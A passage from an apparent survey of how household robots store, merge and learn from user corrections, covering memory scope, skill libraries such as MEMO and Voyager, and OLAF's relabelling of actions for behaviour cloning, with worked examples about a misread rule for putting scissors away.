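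*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* provides some evidence about the factor for following a rule. In its experiment, GPT-4o's success rate when it had to use one stored record was about 0.9 times its rate with complete instructions. Those records were correct, and a planner might be less likely to follow a rule that sounds odd, so 0.9 is a plausible estimate for this example rather than a measured value.

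The table also assumes that the entry stays in place. Suppose instead that each time it spoils a task there is a probability q that the user notices, objects and gets the entry removed. With n later tasks and a probability s that the entry spoils any one of them while it lasts, the expected number of spoiled tasks is

(1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ) / q.

With q = 0.25, this gives about 3.1 tasks for the narrow entry and 4.0 for the general one, so the gap shrinks to about one task. An attentive user who can remove entries therefore helps more than filing entries carefully. But this may not help with the scissors, because a person who finds them in the bottom drawer may just take them out and say nothing. As q approaches zero, the numbers return to 5.4 and 20.25.

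### When a question is worth asking

The expected loss from storing the entry is the reach multiplied by the probability that the robot has misread the correction. If that probability is 20%, storing the scissors rule spoils an average of 0.2 × 5.4 = 1.08 tasks under the narrow label and 0.2 × 20.25 = 4.05 under the general one. The robot could instead use one question to read the rule back to the user.

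Let m be the probability of a misreading, d the probability that the question exposes it, and c the cost of the question, measured in spoiled tasks. Asking pays when

c < m × d × reach.

Suppose ten short questions annoy the user about as much as one misplaced pair of scissors, so that c = 0.1. If the question always exposed a misreading, asking would be worthwhile for the narrow entry if the misreading rate were above roughly 2%, and for the general preference if it were above 0.5%. If the question exposed only half of misreadings, both thresholds would double. Nobody has measured the misreading rate for stored corrections, but the related error rates are far above these thresholds.

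Filing everything narrowly would also reduce the loss, but it gives up most of the benefit when the interpreter was right. If a correct entry spares the user one correction each time the robot retrieves and follows it, a correct rule about scissors saves 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 corrections under the narrow label and 27 under the general one. With an 80% chance of being right, and counting a spared correction as equal to a spoiled task, the expected net benefit is 17.55 under the general label and 4.68 under the narrow one. A designer who looks only at averages will therefore store corrections broadly and accept the misreadings. The question is attractive because it removes part of the loss without giving up the benefit.

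The comparison changes when a spoiled task is much worse than a repeated correction. A misread rule about where the kitchen knives go can hurt someone, while the user can restate a forgotten preference in one sentence. The fifth question of the evening is also more annoying than the first. A robot that can ask only once an evening should ask about an entry it is about to save as a general preference.

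### How later text stores limit scope

Several newer systems store preferences or corrections as text and try to limit their effects at different stages. The planner of Wang and colleagues does this mainly when it writes to memory. It keeps one text file per user, containing short facts such as "diet: vegetarian; does not eat meat". Its rule against storing temporary requests also covers prohibitions, so it does not store "I don't want meat today". When a user called Bob says that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, the planner stores the fact about the charger but not the departure time.

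Once a misread line passes this rule, little else prevents it from being used. The planner receives every user's file with every request, so the probability of retrieval is 1, as in the library of Chen and colleagues. Headings separate each user's facts, and the prompt instructs the planner to apply only the speaker's. If no one has said who they are, the planner acts for a default user.

Wang and colleagues tested this separation on a real arm that packed items for outings. All 16 subtasks suited the user when memory held one profile, and 16 of 18 did when it held two people's profiles. This difference is too small to tell interference between profiles from ordinary planning errors. They also had users revise a dietary preference before asking for a sandwich, and 20 of 24 subtasks were then correct, compared with 24 of 24 before any revision. A new value overwrites an old one only if both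 have the same key, such as "diet", so the planner has to find and delete any other line that the change has made obsolete.

Other designs edit the wording of the entry. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), a language model uses the user's feedback to edit a numbered list of rules about what the robot ARMAR-7 should remember. The prompt allows the model to merge similar rules but warns against inventing overly general ones, though it is doubtful how much this warning achieves. All three rules in the published example begin with "Always record and retain the exact time", and one of them, which may well have started as a remark about keys, covers any "valuable item (e.g., keys)". A misreading in this list would change what the robot can recall later, and a user would discover it only when they asked about something the robot had already discarded.

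*Pack It My Way* (2026) stores a correction as a spatial relation. When a resident tells a human expert or a voice agent where an object the robot has placed should go instead, the system records that place relative to two other objects. If those objects move, the robot works out the new place from the relation. This is a sensible compromise between repeating the old coordinates and inventing a rule for all packing. The method still assumes that the resident cared about those two objects rather than, say, keeping the item near the edge of the box.

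A system can also widen a stored correction on purpose. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the robot plans with a list of features, each a piece of code that measures something such as the distance to an object. When the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model GPT-4o adds the laptop to the list, widens the entry to all electronics and removes features it considers irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. Most laptop owners probably want the wider entry, but one remark has changed how the robot behaves around phones and calculators and removed a feature the user never mentioned.

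The household system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) looks up stored preferences on demand. When someone asks for afternoon tea, for example, the agent can retrieve a preference for sugar-free drinks and use it to interpret the request. The agent then combines this with current observations and safety limits and sends a structured request to the robot, so stored text never controls the motors directly. This protects against text that would cause a dangerous movement, but it wouldn't help with the scissors, because putting them in the bottom drawer is a safe request.

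Some robot memories avoid storing misread corrections because they don't store what users say. In *RoboMemory* (Lei, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a language model summarises the robot's own successes and failures after each task. The model can still attribute a failure to the wrong cause.

Evidence that scope gets lost in text comes mainly from software agents rather than robots. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how a note can keep a preference but drop the conditions that limited it, even when the original record was accurate. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory software still stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the supposed preference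 without checking. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases where an agent applied one user's valid preference to other people or to a shared decision, and recommends that agents check a memory's scope before using it.

Robots that use similar text files and language models probably share these weaknesses. A robot has the advantage that it can look into the drawer before it obeys a note about it, but none of the robot systems above requires that check before using a preference.

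### Keeping several readings instead of one sentence

All these stores fix one reading of a correction when they write the entry. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried in simulation to postpone that choice. In their example, which closely resembles the scissors example, a robot puts a glass of water next to a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge, and the two rules lead to different placements once someone moves the laptop. Zhang and colleagues call the set of situations to which the correction applies its "reach", which corresponds to scope, not to the number of spoiled tasks.

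Their method, the scope ladder, works from yes-or-no verdicts on what the robot did:

1. If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, that memory decides.
2. Otherwise, three predictors each estimate whether the action would be acceptable. One looks at the most similar past scenes. Another keeps about 1,800 possible rules and shifts weight towards those that fit the verdicts. The last is a simple statistical model for requirements that none of the rules can express.
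3. The ladder averages the three estimates. A predictor's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to all the earlier verdicts before seeing them, so a predictor that keeps being surprised loses influence.
4. The robot asks a question if the best action has an estimated chance between 25% and 75% of being acceptable and it has questions left. Otherwise it acts if the chance is at least 50% and holds off if it is lower.

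After a person says "Not there", the rules about the laptop and the edge both keep their weight, and a later verdict can distinguish between them. In tests on 150 simulated sites, an acceptable action earned one point, a wrong action lost one and a question lost half a point. In scenes new to the robot, it averaged 0.583 points per job with the ladder and 0.532 with only a memory of similar cases. It asked 1.65 questions per 36 jobs with the ladder and 2.79 with the memory. A robot that knew the hidden rule would have scored 0.864, and much of the shortfall came from errors in perceiving the scene.

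Zhang and colleagues then compared the ladder with language-model agents on a simulated robot that pushed objects across a table. On 120 scored jobs, the ladder completed 96 acceptably, an agent based on gpt-6.1-sol with editable rules completed 94, and an adaptation of DROC completed 93. On a fresh set of 120 jobs, the ladder again completed 96, while an adaptation of the planner by Wang and colleagues completed 90 and ran out of time on nine. The adaptations replaced spoken corrections with bare verdicts and kept only part of each original system, so these results don't show how DROC itself would compare. Zhang and colleagues could also use the hidden rule to count errors that a robot's own success signal would miss. In the first comparison, the ladder physically completed 108 jobs, but only 96 met the requirement.

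In the same comparison, the ladder asked 6 optional questions and completed 12 wrong actions, while the gpt-6.1-sol agent asked 11 and completed 8. If each acceptable action adds one point, each wrong action subtracts one and each optional question subtracts c, the ladder scores 96 − 12 − 6c and the agent scores 94 − 8 − 11c. The agent therefore scores higher when c is below 0.4, meaning that a household minds an optional question less than 0.4 times as much as a wrong action.

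The feedback in these simulations was always correct, so they contain no planted misreading either. The closest case is a requirement that changes without notice, which makes correct entries wrong. In the 30 jobs after such changes, the ladder completed 17 acceptably and the adaptation of the planner by Wang and colleagues completed 22, although the ladder had done better while the requirements stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting old approvals of an action once a new verdict contradicted them. In recurring scenes, this raised the average score after a change from 0.351 to 0.378, closing about 5% of the gap to the 0.883 that a robot with perfect knowledge would have scored. The deletion removed individual memories, but the weights on the general rules still reflected the old verdicts.

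## Merging corrections into reusable skill code

CRAFT keeps competing readings open, but a robot that stores every correction separately will eventually have too many to use. After some months it might hold 50 remarks about opening doors, many repetitive and some contradictory. Christie and colleagues use this example to explain why their system, MEMO (Memory Enhanced Manipulation), merges corrections from many people into a smaller set of general advice and code. Merging makes sense for corrections to movements, because a grip that opens a toaster door works for every user. But MEMO has no separate procedure for corrections that reflect personal preference, such as where scissors belong.

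### From a remark to a template

MEMO keeps its entries in a database called the skillbook. Each entry has a key, which the robot uses to find it, and some content, which is either advice or code. An entry comes about as follows:

1. A language model picks the next subtask, such as OPEN(cabinet), and writes code for it. The user watches and can interrupt at any time.
2. If the user interrupts, the model paraphrases the correction and leaves out anything too specific. An instruction to put the gripper at certain coordinates to grab a handle becomes "move to the door handle".
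3. MEMO files specific advice under the action and the object, such as "open" and "toaster". It files general advice, such as staying a safe height above the table, under one global key. A single remark can produce both kinds.
4. If nobody interrupts, the model turns the code it has just run into a template, a function that takes positions as parameters instead of fixed numbers. MEMO files this under the action and object too.
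5. Later, while the robot is idle, MEMO groups the advice that shares a key. It gives each group to a language model together with any matching template, and the model writes a shorter list. According to Christie and colleagues, this step also drops advice that conflicts with the template.

When the robot starts a new subtask, it scores each entry by how well the key matches:

r(q, v) = [λ₁ cos(q_act, v_act) + λ₂ cos(q_obj, v_obj)] / (λ₁ + λ₂)

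Here q stands for the new subtask and v for the entry's key. Each has an action part and an object part, and each part is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the words. The cosine is close to 1 when two meanings are similar. The designers choose the positive weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The weights given to action and object similarity affect how far a misread correction spreads. Suppose the robot has filed advice under "place" and "scissors" and now has to place a pen. The cosine similarity is 1 for the actions and, say, 0.2 for the objects. With equal weights, the entry scores 0.6. If the action counts three times as much as the object, it scores 0.8, so the advice about scissors is more likely to enter the prompt for the pen.

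The language model reads the retrieved template and the advice, then writes new code for the current scene, so the robot doesn't run the template as it stands.

### What the study measured

Twenty people filled the skillbook by correcting a simulated arm in half-hour sessions, and some took part more than once. They gave 224 corrections across a list of 20 tasks, with each person starting where the previous one had stopped. Picking up a can took two corrections and seasoning food took 37. After each correction, the arm tried the subtask again with the new advice in its skillbook, so later participants were correcting a robot that earlier ones had already influenced.

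Christie and colleagues then tested the arm on five tasks for which it had received no corrections: placing an apple on a table, pouring from a can, closing a bottle, emptying a cabinet and putting food in an oven. In simulation, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time with the merging step and 42% without it. For "Pour the can" the figures were 100% and 40%, because before merging the robot retrieved skillbook advice unrelated to pouring, which led it to write worse code.

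The other simulated results are less clear. One comparison system had no skillbook. Another, DROC-V, was a version of DROC that received the same corrections as MEMO but had no code templates, general advice or merging. The paper's text gives a success rate of 40% for the system with no skillbook and 28% for DROC-V, but a figure caption gives 40% for DROC-V, so DROC-V may have done worse than the system with no skillbook or about as well. The number of attempts is also uncertain. Christie and colleagues describe success rates over five trials, which would make 25 attempts across five tasks, but a success rate of exactly 78% or 42% isn't possible with 25 attempts.

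In the test on a real arm, the robot used the skillbook from the simulation and attempted the same five tasks five times each. People could correct it up to five times per attempt. The fourth system in the comparison, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model that Christie and colleagues had trained on real demonstrations of all 25 tasks.

| System | Successes in 25 attempts | Success rate | Average corrections |
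|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 22 | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 21 | 84% | 2.20 |
| DROC-V | 15 | 60% | 2.76 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 12% | none reported |

Merging made a difference of one attempt here, with the oven. The number of corrections is a better measure, because a person who may step in five times can help even a robot with a poor memory succeed. Merging reduced the number of corrections, but with so few attempts the size of the benefit is uncertain.

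All these numbers measure whether the arm completed the task. Nobody asked the participants whether the merged advice still matched what they meant.

### Can successful code settle a disagreement?

When two corrections contradict each other, merging them requires choosing between them. Christie and colleagues argue for using the template because it comes from code that worked, so good advice should agree with it. This is reasonable when the disagreement is about what is physically possible. Suppose one person advises gripping a handle from the side and another advises gripping it from above. If a side grip opens the door 90% of the time when the first person is right and 10% of the time when the second is, one success with a side grip multiplies the odds that the first person is right by nine.

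Putting the scissors away successfully doesn't change the odds of each reading, just as success didn't for the four readings of the remark, because the robot can use either drawer whenever both have room. Testing whether the code works can reveal advice that makes a movement fail, but not a misread preference when both actions succeed.

A template saved from a misread correction can cause the merging step to drop the right advice. Suppose the robot has misread "No, not in there", used the bottom drawer and saved the code as its template for putting scissors away. A month later the user finds the scissors, says "These go in the top drawer" and moves them there by hand. The robot stores the remark but has no new code to go with it, because the user did the work. When the merging step runs, the only template matches the misreading and conflicts with the correct advice. If the model drops whatever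 conflicts with the template, it loses the correction that would have repaired the mistake and keeps the misreading, because the misreading is what the robot acted on.

MEMO's definition of success adds to this problem. Christie and colleagues' published system prompt instructs the model to treat its code as successful if the user did not interrupt. This was a fair assumption in the study, where a participant watched every subtask and had come to give feedback. At home the user may be in another room, and a template can enter the skillbook because nobody was watching.

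It is also unclear how often MEMO drops conflicting advice. The published prompt for the merging step contains no instruction to do so. Its instructions are to keep every "do" and "don't", merge only what is redundant, and make sure the advice covers the movement in the template. A model that followed them closely would keep both remarks about the top drawer, or look for a wording that fits both. The experiment doesn't show how often advice is dropped either, because the version without merging lacks the grouping, the rewriting and the comparison with templates, so their effects can't be separated. The gain of 36 percentage points in simulation is good evidence for the whole step, but not for the claim that success identifies the right correction. A fairer test would run the merging step with and without templates on a skillbook that contains a few corrections known to be misread, some about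 movements and some about preferences.

A merging step can preserve a conflict instead of choosing one side. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for software agents, prompts its model to keep both sides, along with any dates or conditions attached to them. The merged text replaces the originals only if it passes three checks: at least 60% of the votes from a panel of model judges must be that nothing was lost, at least 45% of the content words must survive, and the text must be at least 10% shorter. Under these rules, a robot would keep both remarks about the drawer and could ask which one still holds. The drawback is a longer memory with unresolved contradictions that the planner has to handle every time it reads them.

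### What merging removes

Even when nothing conflicts, each step of the process makes a misreading harder to recognize. Paraphrasing removes the user's own words. MEMO's prompt instructs the model not to store feedback verbatim and to relate it to the task and the surroundings, which is sensible for feedback like "a bit more to the left". But "No, not in there" might become "use a different drawer for scissors", which no longer shows that the user gave no reason and named no other place. A better language model reading the skillbook a year later could not recover the four readings from that sentence.

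The paraphrase can also add details. One sample entry in the prompt is advice to grip a cabinet handle in a certain way "because the cabinet opens prismatically", meaning it slides straight out. The prompt doesn't show whether the user gave that reason or the model inferred it. The sample also includes a general rule about all such doors, derived from that entry and filed under the global key. If the model treated the scissors this way, one short remark would produce two entries in different places, and deleting one would leave the other.

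The merging step also mixes different people's corrections together. The model receives a list of sentences and perhaps a template, with no speakers or dates. For example, three members of a household might each correct the robot at the top drawer, one because it was full that day, another because a small child was visiting, and the third because the drawer was sticking and needed oil. From their paraphrased remarks, the model could reasonably write "Put scissors and other sharp items in the bottom drawer". This looks like a rule that the whole household agrees on, although none of them asked for it and all three reasons may no longer apply a week later.

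Engineers have seen the same loss in software agents. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry from a fixed list of fields and dropped all the others without warning, including the number of experiences that supported a lesson. An early version of the counting code also counted an experience twice if the language model listed it twice. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge, and they copy over word for word any lesson the model leaves out. A robot could make the same checks when merging corrections, with little extra work.

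The most detailed measurements also come from software agents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. One cause they identify is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, so the lesson seems relevant to tasks it doesn't fit.

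They also compared several ways of updating the memory over a longer series of puzzles:

| What the model could do to its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Keep the original records without writing lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting a lesson did less harm than rewriting it, perhaps because a rewritten lesson can be wrong and still look sound. These results don't carry over directly to MEMO, which merges only entries about the same action and object, since keeping different kinds of task apart also helped in the puzzle experiments. MEMO's own results also show that merging can improve a robot's performance. Still, the harm from rewriting is a good reason to keep the original correction next to the merged entry. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) similarly argue that a wrong update to a software agent's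 memory can't be undone if it overwrites old values. Without the original corrections, nobody could recompute a merged entry after withdrawing one of them.

The template hides the misreading most thoroughly. After the robot has used the bottom drawer without complaint, its saved code might look like this invented example:

```python
def put_away_scissors(scissors_pos, drawer="bottom"):
    pick_up(scissors_pos)
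    place_in(drawer)
```

MEMO's prompt forbids fixed coordinates in a template, but it doesn't forbid a default value such as `"bottom"`, which the function uses whenever the calling program doesn't supply another. A programmer who reads the code may assume that the bottom drawer is easier for the arm to reach. The sentence "the user does not want scissors in the top drawer" was wrong, but the user could deny it because it was a claim about them. A robot that reads its rules back for confirmation would not mention the default, because it isn't stored as a rule.

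### Skills that use other skills

A skill library differs most from a list of written rules in that its functions can become part of larger functions. The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 write programs for a Minecraft character, such as one for making a stone shovel. A program entered the library only after GPT-4, given a separate prompt, judged that it had achieved its task. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs and added them to the code-writing prompt, with an instruction to write code that later programs could build on.

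The skill library clearly helped Voyager, which made a diamond tool in one of three runs with it and in none without it. Without the library, Voyager's progress also tended to level off in the later stages. But every larger program relies on the check that admitted the smaller programs it uses. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this check sometimes fails. In their example, it didn't count spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider, so it rejected a success. Accepting a failure is worse for later programs, because they can then reuse the faulty code.

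According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), robot systems adopted this kind of library and now differ mainly in what they store and which checks an entry must pass to be added. In the household example, the robot might write two larger programs, `tidy_desk` and `clear_craft_table`, that both call `put_away_scissors`. Under the earlier assumptions, the misread rule had a reach of 5.4 tasks as a narrow written entry, a figure that allowed for the robot sometimes failing to find or follow the rule. A function call needs no such allowance, because the computer runs it every time. If the two larger programs run a combined 20 times in the same period and the top drawer has room three times out of four, they add 20 × 0.75 = 15 spoiled tasks, bringing the total to 20.4.

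Once someone finds the fault, how much a single correction repairs depends on how the programs are connected. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses both common arrangements. In one, the agent copies a skill's code into its own program. In the other, the program contains only the skill's name, and the system looks up the code when it runs. If `tidy_desk` and `clear_craft_table` look up the function by name, correcting the default once repairs everything. If they contain copies, correcting the original prevents the 5.4 spoiled tasks but not the other 15. MEMO writes new code using a template as a guide, which is closer to copying, and the new code may differ enough from the template that a search for matching text would miss it.

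Copying code is common in current robot libraries. In *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and improved programs for a two-armed robot. The agent learned from the robot's failures, not from human corrections. It started each new task from the most similar existing program, and average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2% on the layouts used for development. In the programs for four later tasks, 39% of the 345 task-specific functions were identical to a function in another task's program. For instance, the agent had copied the code for planning grasps and arm movements from an object-sorting program into programs for packing boxes and handling bottles, eggs and laptops.

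The project had a fault in a widely used component, although nobody planted faults in these functions to test how far they would spread. An early version of the code that computes joint angles sometimes gave angles beyond the arm's limits, which swung the arm backward, and planning could take several hundred seconds. Replacing that code cut planning to between 1 and 15 seconds without changes to the other skills. A fault like this is easy to notice because the arm visibly moves the wrong way.

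Less obvious faults got past the robot's own checks. Late in development, the robot failed 26 of 202 attempts to store tools in a box, and in 24 of those failures every step had passed its check. Sun and colleagues noticed the failures only because the simulator scored the finished task separately. They therefore test every change on whole tasks before adopting it, which is a much stronger safeguard than checking individual steps. These tests still need a definition of success that includes what the person wants. If the simulator counted the scissors as put away in either drawer, `put_away_scissors` would pass whichever drawer the person wanted.

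Some maintenance tools try to follow a fault from one skill to the next. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, tested one on text-only household tasks with software agents. It gives each skill s a local risk score, based on signs of trouble such as failures, mismatched inputs and missing checks, and then adds some of the risk from the skills whose output s needs:

R_new(s) = (1 − α) × R_local(s) + α × (highest current risk among those skills)

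The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much risk passes from a skill to the skills that depend on it. With α = 0.5, a placing skill with a local risk of 0.1 that depends on a drawer-opening skill with a risk of 0.8 gets a score of 0.45. The tool can then add a check to the placing skill before that skill has failed.

This works only if the tool knows which skills depend on each other. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) uses such links to retrieve skills for software agents but never revises the links after building them, so a wrong link persists and can steer the agent towards an outdated skill. For the scissors, even a perfect set of links would not help much, because the function that chooses the bottom drawer runs often, accepts the right inputs and never fails. It therefore gets a low risk score and can pass only a low score along the links. If the tool noticed that the function had no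 check and added one, the check would presumably confirm that the scissors were in the drawer named in the code.

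## Training a correction into the robot's policy

If a robot learns a misread correction by changing the weights of its policy, no line of text contains the mistake, unlike in skill code, where a programmer who knows where to look can find the word `"bottom"`. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to build OLAF, a system that learns corrections by changing these weights. They describe it as the first that can update a neural network policy from non-experts' spoken or typed corrections.

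There were two reasons for changing the weights instead of storing the sentence. "Move to the left" helps only when the target is on the left, and a network that sees camera images can learn when to make that movement. The network also responded in under a tenth of a second, while a call to the language model took one to five seconds.

### How OLAF turns a sentence into training data

OLAF works in five steps:

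1. The robot attempts a task with its current policy. If the user thinks it will fail, they press a stop button and type what it should have done, such as "you should move to your left".
2. OLAF selects the 15 time steps before the stop, which cover about two seconds. People need a second or two to notice a mistake and react, so the mistake probably lies in this stretch.
3. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers, and a short list of possible movements. Each movement changes one dimension only, for example forward, left, down or a turn of the wrist. GPT-4 picks one, and a separate query settles whether the gripper should be open or closed.
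4. OLAF adds the chosen movement to each of the 15 actions that the robot actually took. Replacing recorded actions with supposedly better ones in this way is called relabelling.
5. OLAF retrains the policy on the relabelled attempts together with the original human demonstrations.

The last step uses behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a dataset. The objective is

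max over π of E₍ₕ,ₐ₎∼D̂₊ [ log π(a | h) ]

Here π is the policy, a is an action in the data, and h is the history of observations and actions before it. D̂₊ is the combined dataset of demonstrations and new attempts, and E is the average over that dataset. π(a | h) is the probability the policy gives a after h, so the policy scores well if it gives the recorded actions high probability. The formula gives an action that GPT-4 chose the same weight as one that a person demonstrated.

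OLAF descends from DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of how to recover once it drifts off course. DAgger therefore runs the policy, asks an expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and trains it on the enlarged dataset. People find it hard to name precise arm movements afterward, without seeing or feeling the arm respond, so later versions have the person take over the controls. In OLAF, Liu and colleagues use GPT-4 as the expert and give it the user's sentence. Because the robot is trained to imitate the expert, it learns GPT-4's interpretation of that sentence, even if the user meant something else.

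### From one misreading to fifteen wrong labels

Liu and colleagues publish an example in which GPT-4 gets part of the geometry wrong. The robot has to pick up a square nut by its handle, and the user tells it not to close the gripper yet and to "move backwards to aim at the handle first". In the coordinates of the prompt, the first number increases towards the front and the second towards the right:

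| | Front–back | Left–right | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | −7 | 7 | 97 |
| Handle | −16 | 13 | 83 |

GPT-4 concludes that the gripper must move backward and slightly to the left, but the handle is to the right of the gripper, since 13 is greater than 7. GPT-4 then picks the backward movement, which the user had named. Liu and colleagues point out the mistake and note that the correction still led to the right action.

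If the user had said only "aim at the handle first", the same mistake could have led GPT-4 to choose "left". OLAF would then have added a leftward movement to all 15 steps, producing 15 observation-action pairs in the training data that steer the arm away from the handle. Because all 15 would come from one decision, they would be no better evidence of what the user wanted than a single pair.

Liu and colleagues also tried a separate query for each of the 15 steps. On the nut task, this raised the policy's success rate from 59.0% with a single query to 60.7%, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. They kept the single query because it needs about a fifteenth of the calls. Fifteen queries might not have protected against a misreading, because GPT-4 would have received the same sentence each time.

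The prompt also defines "left" as a decrease in the second coordinate. A user who faces the robot and means their own left would get 15 wrong labels even if GPT-4 followed the prompt perfectly.

In the scissors example, the user stops the arm above the full top drawer and types "No, not in there". GPT-4 might interpret this to mean that the gripper should stay closed and the arm should move up. The 15 new pairs would then connect images of scissors above an open drawer with that movement. These pairs can preserve more than a written rule does, because the images may show that the drawer is full. But nothing marks the full drawer as the reason for the correction, so the network could just as well respond to the scissors, the open drawer or the evening light in the kitchen.

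The network would have to learn which of these matters from the rest of the data. If the older demonstrations include scissors going into the same drawer when it had room, the network could learn that fullness matters. If they don't, the robot may hesitate above every open drawer. The household would see only an odd habit, and somebody would have to trace it back to the training data.

### How much of the improvement came from the words

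Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks in which the only human input was to stop the robot and correct it in writing. A student with no robotics experience wrote the corrections. The simplest comparison was self-imitation, in which the policy trained on the same attempts without any relabelling, mistakes included. In a second comparison GPT-4 relabelled the actions without seeing the user's sentence. Short corrections named an object ("Move closer to the cup"), and long ones also gave a direction. The success rates, in percent, were:

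| Task | Self-imitation | No feedback | Short feedback | Long feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Threading | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| Square nut | 41.0 | 44.0 | 48.7 | 59.0 |
| Coffee machine | 16.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.0 |

Long corrections raised success by an average of 17.8 percentage points over self-imitation, and GPT-4 achieved 9.4 of those points without the words. The share gained without the words varied greatly between tasks. With the coffee machine, 29.3 of the 35 points came without them, enough on their own to almost triple the success rate. With the square nut, only 3 of the 18 points did, and in threading the gain appeared only with long corrections.

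The numbers are averages over three training runs, using each run's best result from several evaluations, so differences of two or three points mean little. Liu and colleagues also report 100 new attempts per task in one place and 50 in another. Neither problem affects the main pattern for the coffee machine or the nut.

GPT-4 could do well without the words because the user had still stopped the robot, which marked the last two seconds as bad, and because the prompt described the task and gave the exact positions of the objects. GPT-4 could often work out a sensible movement from the prompt alone. A study by Kwon and colleagues suggests that the exact positions matter. They had GPT-5 mini watch videos of failed attempts and write its own corrections, and it repaired none of the failures in up to ten tries. A person's corrections repaired 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks, although trying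 again without a correction might have fixed some of those.

The other possible reason is that self-imitation trains the robot on its own mistakes, so removing them from the data might help regardless of what replaces them. Liu and colleagues did not test simply deleting the 15 steps, but a related comparison gives a hint. When a person could also take over the arm, they combined OLAF with Sirius, a method that gives less weight to the moments before a takeover. Relabelling those moments raised Sirius's average success by only about one point. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the low weight, which also weakens the new labels. The small gain would fit equally well with the idea that most of the benefit comes from no longer imitating the mistake.

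On a real arm, where the person also took over physically, OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% when the robot put two items into a bin, and from 52.9% to 70.6% on a longer task with a drawer and a basket. Each figure comes from 34 trials of one trained policy. The first gain, 13 more successes, is unlikely to be chance, but the second is only six and could be. The comparison policy learned from the same takeovers without relabelling and kept some of the robot's errors, such as letting go of an object too early. Liu and colleagues did not test the real arm without the user's words, so it is unknown how much the words contributed.

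A higher success rate doesn't show that OLAF interpreted the corrections correctly. Liu and colleagues report how often the trained policies succeeded, but not how often GPT-4's labels matched what the user meant. They could have measured this match in simulation by asking the user to choose a movement from the same list before GPT-4 did, then counting how often the two choices were the same.

### When good data outweighs a wrong label

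A few wrong labels may do no harm in a large dataset. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates the action that a person's label gives from the ideal action they meant to teach. Call the ideal action a* and a wrong label w, and take all the training pairs whose observations look alike to the network. If a share p of them carries w and the rest carry a*, the effect depends on how training measures errors:

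- With squared error, the best single prediction is the average, (1 − p)a* + pw. If the right movement is 2 cm to the left, the wrong one is 2 cm to the right, and p is 0.25, the arm moves 1 cm to the left.
- With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, so the arm moves the full 2 cm to the left until wrong labels make up half of the pairs.
- With the log-probability in OLAF's objective, a policy that can represent both movements maximizes (1 − p) log π(a*) + p log π(w). The maximum lies at π(w) = p, so a quarter of the movements go the wrong way.

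*AWLS* (2026) describes something like the third case in simulated hand tasks. Behaviour cloning treated clean and noisy demonstrations alike, so the robot's movements spread across both. Every method in the comparison got worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew.

The effect of wrong labels depends on their share among similar situations, not in the whole dataset. Fifteen wrong pairs have little effect in a situation that also has 1,485 good ones, because p is then 0.01. But the user presses the stop button when the robot has gone somewhere it shouldn't be, and the demonstrations may contain very few examples from there. With five good pairs, p is 0.75 and the wrong movement wins under all three measures. DAgger is useful because it collects labels in situations where the robot has few, but those are also the situations where a wrong label does the most damage. One wrong movement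 can also carry the arm into situations with even less data. This is why, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy can imitate its data closely and still fail at the task.

More data helps only if the errors differ. Errors to the left and right roughly cancel out under squared error if they are equally common. If GPT-4 always mistakes the user's left for the robot's left, each new correction adds 15 more errors in the same direction, and p goes up.

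An experiment on a real arm shows how much damage a consistent error can do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained policies on 130 demonstrations of placing one cup inside another. In 30 of them, the person released the cup at the same kind of wrong place, so that it toppled. They then compared each policy with one that had trained on the 100 good demonstrations alone:

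| Policy | Successes with all 130 | Successes with the 100 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, a network trained from scratch | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

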